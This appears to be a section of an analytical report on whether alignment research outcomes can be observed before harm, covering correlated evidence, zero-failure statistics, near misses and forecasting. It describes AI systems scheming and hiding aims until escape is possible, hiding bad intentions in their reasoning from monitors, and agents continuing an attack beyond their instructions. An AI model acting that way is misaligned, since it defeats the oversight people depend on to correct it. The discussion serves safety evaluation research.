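Evaluation awareness limits this approach too. If a model can tell that the held-back requirements are tests, passing thousands of them may show only how it behaves when tested.

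## Whether the outcome of alignment research can be observed in time

Researchers can check an alignment test for today's models by watching how those models behave in real use. They can't yet do this for systems more capable than people. Once such systems are in use, their behaviour will show whether alignment research worked, but if it failed, people may no longer be able to correct the mistake.

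### The argument from missing feedback

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. At each stage, people and agents study the next system and estimate the chance that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, assume that the agents do not sabotage the research. They argue that the plan could still lead people to deploy a dangerous system while confident that it was safe. The core of the argument has four premises:

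- Nobody can safely observe the property of interest in an advanced system. Researchers can't put the system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens.
- Research must therefore target proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the advanced system, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.
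- Errors in different studies are correlated, because the studies share assumptions and methods, and the researchers share biases.
- People may discover that an assessment was wrong only after the harm.

The last premise sets alignment apart from most sciences, where later work usually exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiment found evidence against the ether in 1887, and Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to abandon it. The mistake lasted for decades and did little harm.

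*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A drug can be tested safely but indirectly on cells in a dish, or directly on a patient, whom it may kill. Someone training an AI system to make money has options in between, such as having it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then run a company. Each step is riskier, but the loss from a failure is limited. Griffin suspects that alignment may have no such middle options.

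### What correlated evidence does to confidence

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

Suppose we initially think a system has a 50 per cent chance of scheming. A safe system passes every study, and a scheming one has a 50 per cent chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a scheming system passes all ten about once in 1,000 times, so ten passes reduce the chance of scheming from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the studies share a flaw that lets a scheming system pass all of them. Ten passes then leave a 9 per cent chance of scheming, and 1,000 more studies with the same possible flaw would hardly reduce it.

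Researchers can allow for correlations they know about. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have proposed drawing networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. But correlations can be unknown or change suddenly. For example, many results might depend on the assumption that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training, and a new model that learned to do so would undermine them all at once. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would then depend on who chose them.

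These problems affect human research too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AI agents do the work, partly because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Training agents to win people's approval also tends to leave mistakes that people don't notice. Some of these may be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

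This part of the argument describes what could go wrong, and there is little evidence on how often it does. The argument still shows that the number of favourable studies is a poor measure of safety. An evaluator would learn more from one study that does not share the others' main assumption than from ten that do.

### How little a clean record proves

A developer might hope to avoid these judgements by pointing to a long record without failures. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

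highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The limit for 1,000 trials is 0.3 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because none of their patients has come to harm. An AI system that performed a million tasks a day with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would fail 3,000 times a day.

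The number of tests needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who regards deploying an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. By its calculation, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would do harm once in 100 uses, and 92,097 if it would do so once in 10,000. Existing tests can easily reach the first number but not the second.

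Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that the figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measurement. Engineers can support such an argument with data on how often parts fail and a list of the ways they can fail. Alignment researchers have no comparable data or list, and the systems they study keep changing.

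The upper limit is also easy to misuse as a cautious estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this can lead to the worse choice. Suppose an old system has a known failure rate of 0.2 per cent, and a new one has completed 1,000 trials without failing. Someone who took the upper limit as the new system's failure rate would keep the old one. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the trials, the new system's expected failure rate is now about 0.1 per cent, so it is probably the better choice. Winkler and colleagues recommend stating prior beliefs openly, because different starting assumptions can lead to different decisions when no failures have occurred.

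All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that someone would have noticed a failure, and that future use resembles the trials. None of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold for AI systems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report results of zero or nearly zero.

The paper's audit found that Anthropic had counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while a report on Google's Gemini used between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. Neither count can simply be used as n, the number of trials. A reported rate of 0 per cent sets no upper limit on the true rate unless the number of trials is also given.

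Failures can also go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly and for how long a trial looked for harm before accepting that none occurred. If monitors detect only one failure in ten, 1,000 apparently clean trials provide about as much evidence as 100 trials in which every failure would be detected, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3 per cent.

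*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a failure that nobody has seen before. The limit is recalculated as test results come in, and testing stops once it is low enough. The limit is guaranteed only if the tests are independent draws from one distribution of tasks, so the guarantee would not carry over to a new model, or to the same model if people started using it for different work.

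A scheming system would violate these assumptions most seriously, because it might misbehave only when it expected to succeed. It could complete a million tasks without ever getting such an opportunity, and n would then be zero for the behaviour that matters most. The absence of a catastrophe that nobody could survive is also weak evidence, since nobody would be left to observe it if it had happened.

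### The case that feedback exists

Less capable systems fail in ways that people can see. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents recognised that an attack was outside their instructions but carried on. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Developers can study such failures and change how they train systems before they build more capable ones.

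Jan Leike argued in an earlier post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that experience with current systems is evidence about later ones. If current systems had been much harder to align, researchers would have had reason to worry more, so success should reassure them at least a little. He accepted that researchers might align easy systems and still fail with hard ones. But he thought people need only align a system good enough to help with the rest of the research, rather than find a permanent solution themselves.

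In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of alignment research by how people can evaluate them. He calls research empirical if experiments can check it. One study he cites trained models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned in other ways too. Another found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning taught it to hide them while it continued to cheat. Researchers can repeat such experiments quickly and can examine a model's internals far more easily than neuroscientists can examine a brain.

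Conceptual research is work that people have to judge by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or proof is available when they need the answer. Examples include early theories of how AI systems might deceive their trainers, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, as the long disagreements in philosophy suggest. What counts as conceptual can change, since researchers can now test some ideas about deception that were once purely theoretical.

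Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that empirical work, without major untestable conceptual advances, will be enough to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best people. Those systems could then help with the conceptual part. He also answers the objection that nobody could ever safely experiment on a superintelligent system. He argues that containing such a system while examining its internal workings should at least be much easier than containing it while putting it to work.

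### How far the two sides conflict

Carlsmith's distinction makes the missing-feedback argument less applicable to much day-to-day alignment research. If a training method is supposed to stop a model from flattering users, developers can deploy the model, count the complaints and try again. But Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about the final step, the safety case. He regards it as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk, and he warns that developers might not get a chance to try again if the safety case has a serious flaw.

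People disagree mainly about how much one generation of systems reveals about the next. A commenter on Griffin's note found it reassuring that AI progress has been continuous and that frequent releases make the gaps between models smaller. Smaller gaps should make each prediction easier, but they also mean more predictions. If there are ten generations, each with a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that nobody can undo, the chance of at least one such mistake is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). With 20 smaller steps, the total risk falls only if the risk at each step is less than about 2.5 per cent.

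Capability can also grow smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly. A system with the goal of escaping human control has no reason to try until it is likely to succeed, so its predecessors might never show the problem. But a series of models with poorly hidden aims would probably include some that tried too early and got caught. We can't tell from current evidence which is more likely. The feedback argument is therefore a convincing reason not to rely on trial and error for the most dangerous failures, but it doesn't show that those failures will come without warning.

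### The claim that alignment cannot be solved

Alignment research might be hard to judge in retrospect for a different reason if it can never be finished. Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. He also argues that even with a fixed definition, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it under all the conditions of real use.

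Großmann bases his case partly on computer science. For sufficiently general AI systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether one has a given alignment property. For simpler networks, a procedure exists but may take too long to be practical. He also argues that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and that systems that behave well alone can behave badly together. In one experiment he cites, groups of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles met business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria.

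Großmann acknowledges that the mathematical results concern the worst case, and he accepts that people can solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions. The results therefore do not support a broad reading of "not solvable". For example, no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Developers might likewise design a system that they can verify, even though they could not verify an arbitrary one.

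Theory could then replace some of the missing observations, as it did for the triple product in fusion. Some researchers propose guaranteeing a system's safety with a mathematical model of the world, a formal definition of safety and a program that checks the system against both. Großmann replies that the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world, a serious objection when the system acts among people.

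Even if alignment will never be finished, evaluators could still assess it in retrospect. Cancer research has no finished state either, and people judge it by how death rates change. Evaluators could judge alignment research by how often AI systems cause specified harms over a given period.

His argument about hindsight is more useful to an evaluator. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm misalignment. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did great damage, someone judging only by consequences would call the system misaligned, even though it had done what its users wanted. Evaluators should therefore write down the intended behaviour in advance. They should also record harm separately from misalignment, since either can occur without the other.

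### Checking predictions against the deployment record

Even if the final outcome may come too late, evaluators can test the judgements that lead up to it. Before each release, a developer could publish numerical predictions, such as how often the model will take a seriously unauthorised action, and compare them with the results a year later. If the developer gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 different behaviours, about 18 of the results should fall inside them.

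*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a smaller version of this skill. A forecaster receives information about 1,000 training examples, a particular kind of misbehaviour and how often a model already shows it. The forecaster estimates the chance that training on the examples will make the misbehaviour emerge. Researchers can run the training and soon check the estimate, so they can score many predictions.

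Comparing a developer's predictions with real use would show whether its assessments are usually too optimistic. This works best for failures that are common and easy to recognise. Suppose a developer predicts one serious failure per 10,000 sessions, and monitors find 50 in five million sessions instead of the expected 500. The model may fail a tenth as often as predicted, or the monitors may be missing nine failures in ten. The developer could check by secretly adding known failures to the records and counting how many the monitors catch. Even if its past predictions were accurate, they would be weak evidence about a new kind of failure that appears only in a more capable system.

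### Replaying completed research

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI research agents on projects that people have already finished. An agent would receive the notes, code and intermediate results up to some point and continue from there, and evaluators would compare its conclusions with the known result and with the human team's work. The project must have ended after the agent's training data was collected, or the agent might reproduce the answer from that data. Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights would be useless as a test, because the training data of any large language model includes its outcome. Older, weaker models have earlier cut-off dates, so more projects are available for testing them.

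Forecasting companies already do something similar. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they give their AI systems snapshots of old data, ask about events that have since happened, and repeat the exercise with different instructions. In September 2026 an AI system won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time.

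Researchers could use the same approach to test how well agents combine correlated evidence. Suppose four events each have an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all four happen is 41 per cent if they are independent, but 80 per cent if they always happen together. Agents that ignored such connections would make predictable errors on a large set of past questions.

Replays of finished projects would show which people, agents and review methods reach correct conclusions when the answer is known but hidden from them. However, finished projects with clear results are probably easier to judge than the open questions in alignment. Success in replays would be good evidence about empirical research but much weaker evidence about conceptual research, where there may be no agreed answer to compare with.

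### Learning from near misses

Nuclear and aviation regulators study near misses as well as disasters, because they cannot wait for a disaster to find out how safe their industries are. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency cooling. They found the problem within half an hour, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not seriously damaged. In March 1979 a very similar sequence at Three Mile Island melted part of the reactor's core. The operators there could have learned what they needed to know from the Davis-Besse incident, but the warning had not reached them.

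After an incident at a nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance that other safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. Adding up these probabilities gives a rough estimate of the accident rate without waiting for accidents. If there were 30 incidents a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming an accident, we would expect an accident about every three years.

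AI developers could analyse incidents such as the Hugging Face attack in the same way, by asking which safeguards limited the harm and how easily those safeguards could have failed. This would identify weak safeguards and show whether the same cause recurs. The estimated probabilities would be much less reliable than in nuclear power, where engineers have long records of how often valves and pumps fail.

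Although near misses can be good evidence of danger, a lack of them is poor evidence of safety. Unlike a sticking valve, a scheming system might avoid near misses until it could succeed, so a fall in reported incidents could mean that systems were safer or that they were better at hiding. It could also mean that more incidents were going undetected. Großmann cites recent audits that found gaps in the monitoring of deployed systems.

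### Scoring past forecasts

When nobody can check a judgement directly, it helps to know whose earlier judgements were right. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts of AI progress with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, even though superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

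| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

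The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

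These results are a good reason to give less weight to people who expected slow progress, and to be careful about dismissing company leaders' forecasts as hype. But most of the forecasts depended on whether one fast trend would continue, so they were not independent tests of judgement. Someone who was simply enthusiastic about AI would have done well on nearly all of them. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

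People who predict AI capabilities well may also fail to predict alignment well. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon solve famous problems can still be wrong about whether it will obey its developers. Forecasts of catastrophe are especially hard to score, because years without one are compatible with both a 5 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of a later disaster. Researchers who disagree about that chance could look for nearer events on which they also disagree, such as whether the next generation of models will hide a planted goal from auditors. They could then publish their predictions before anyone runs the test.
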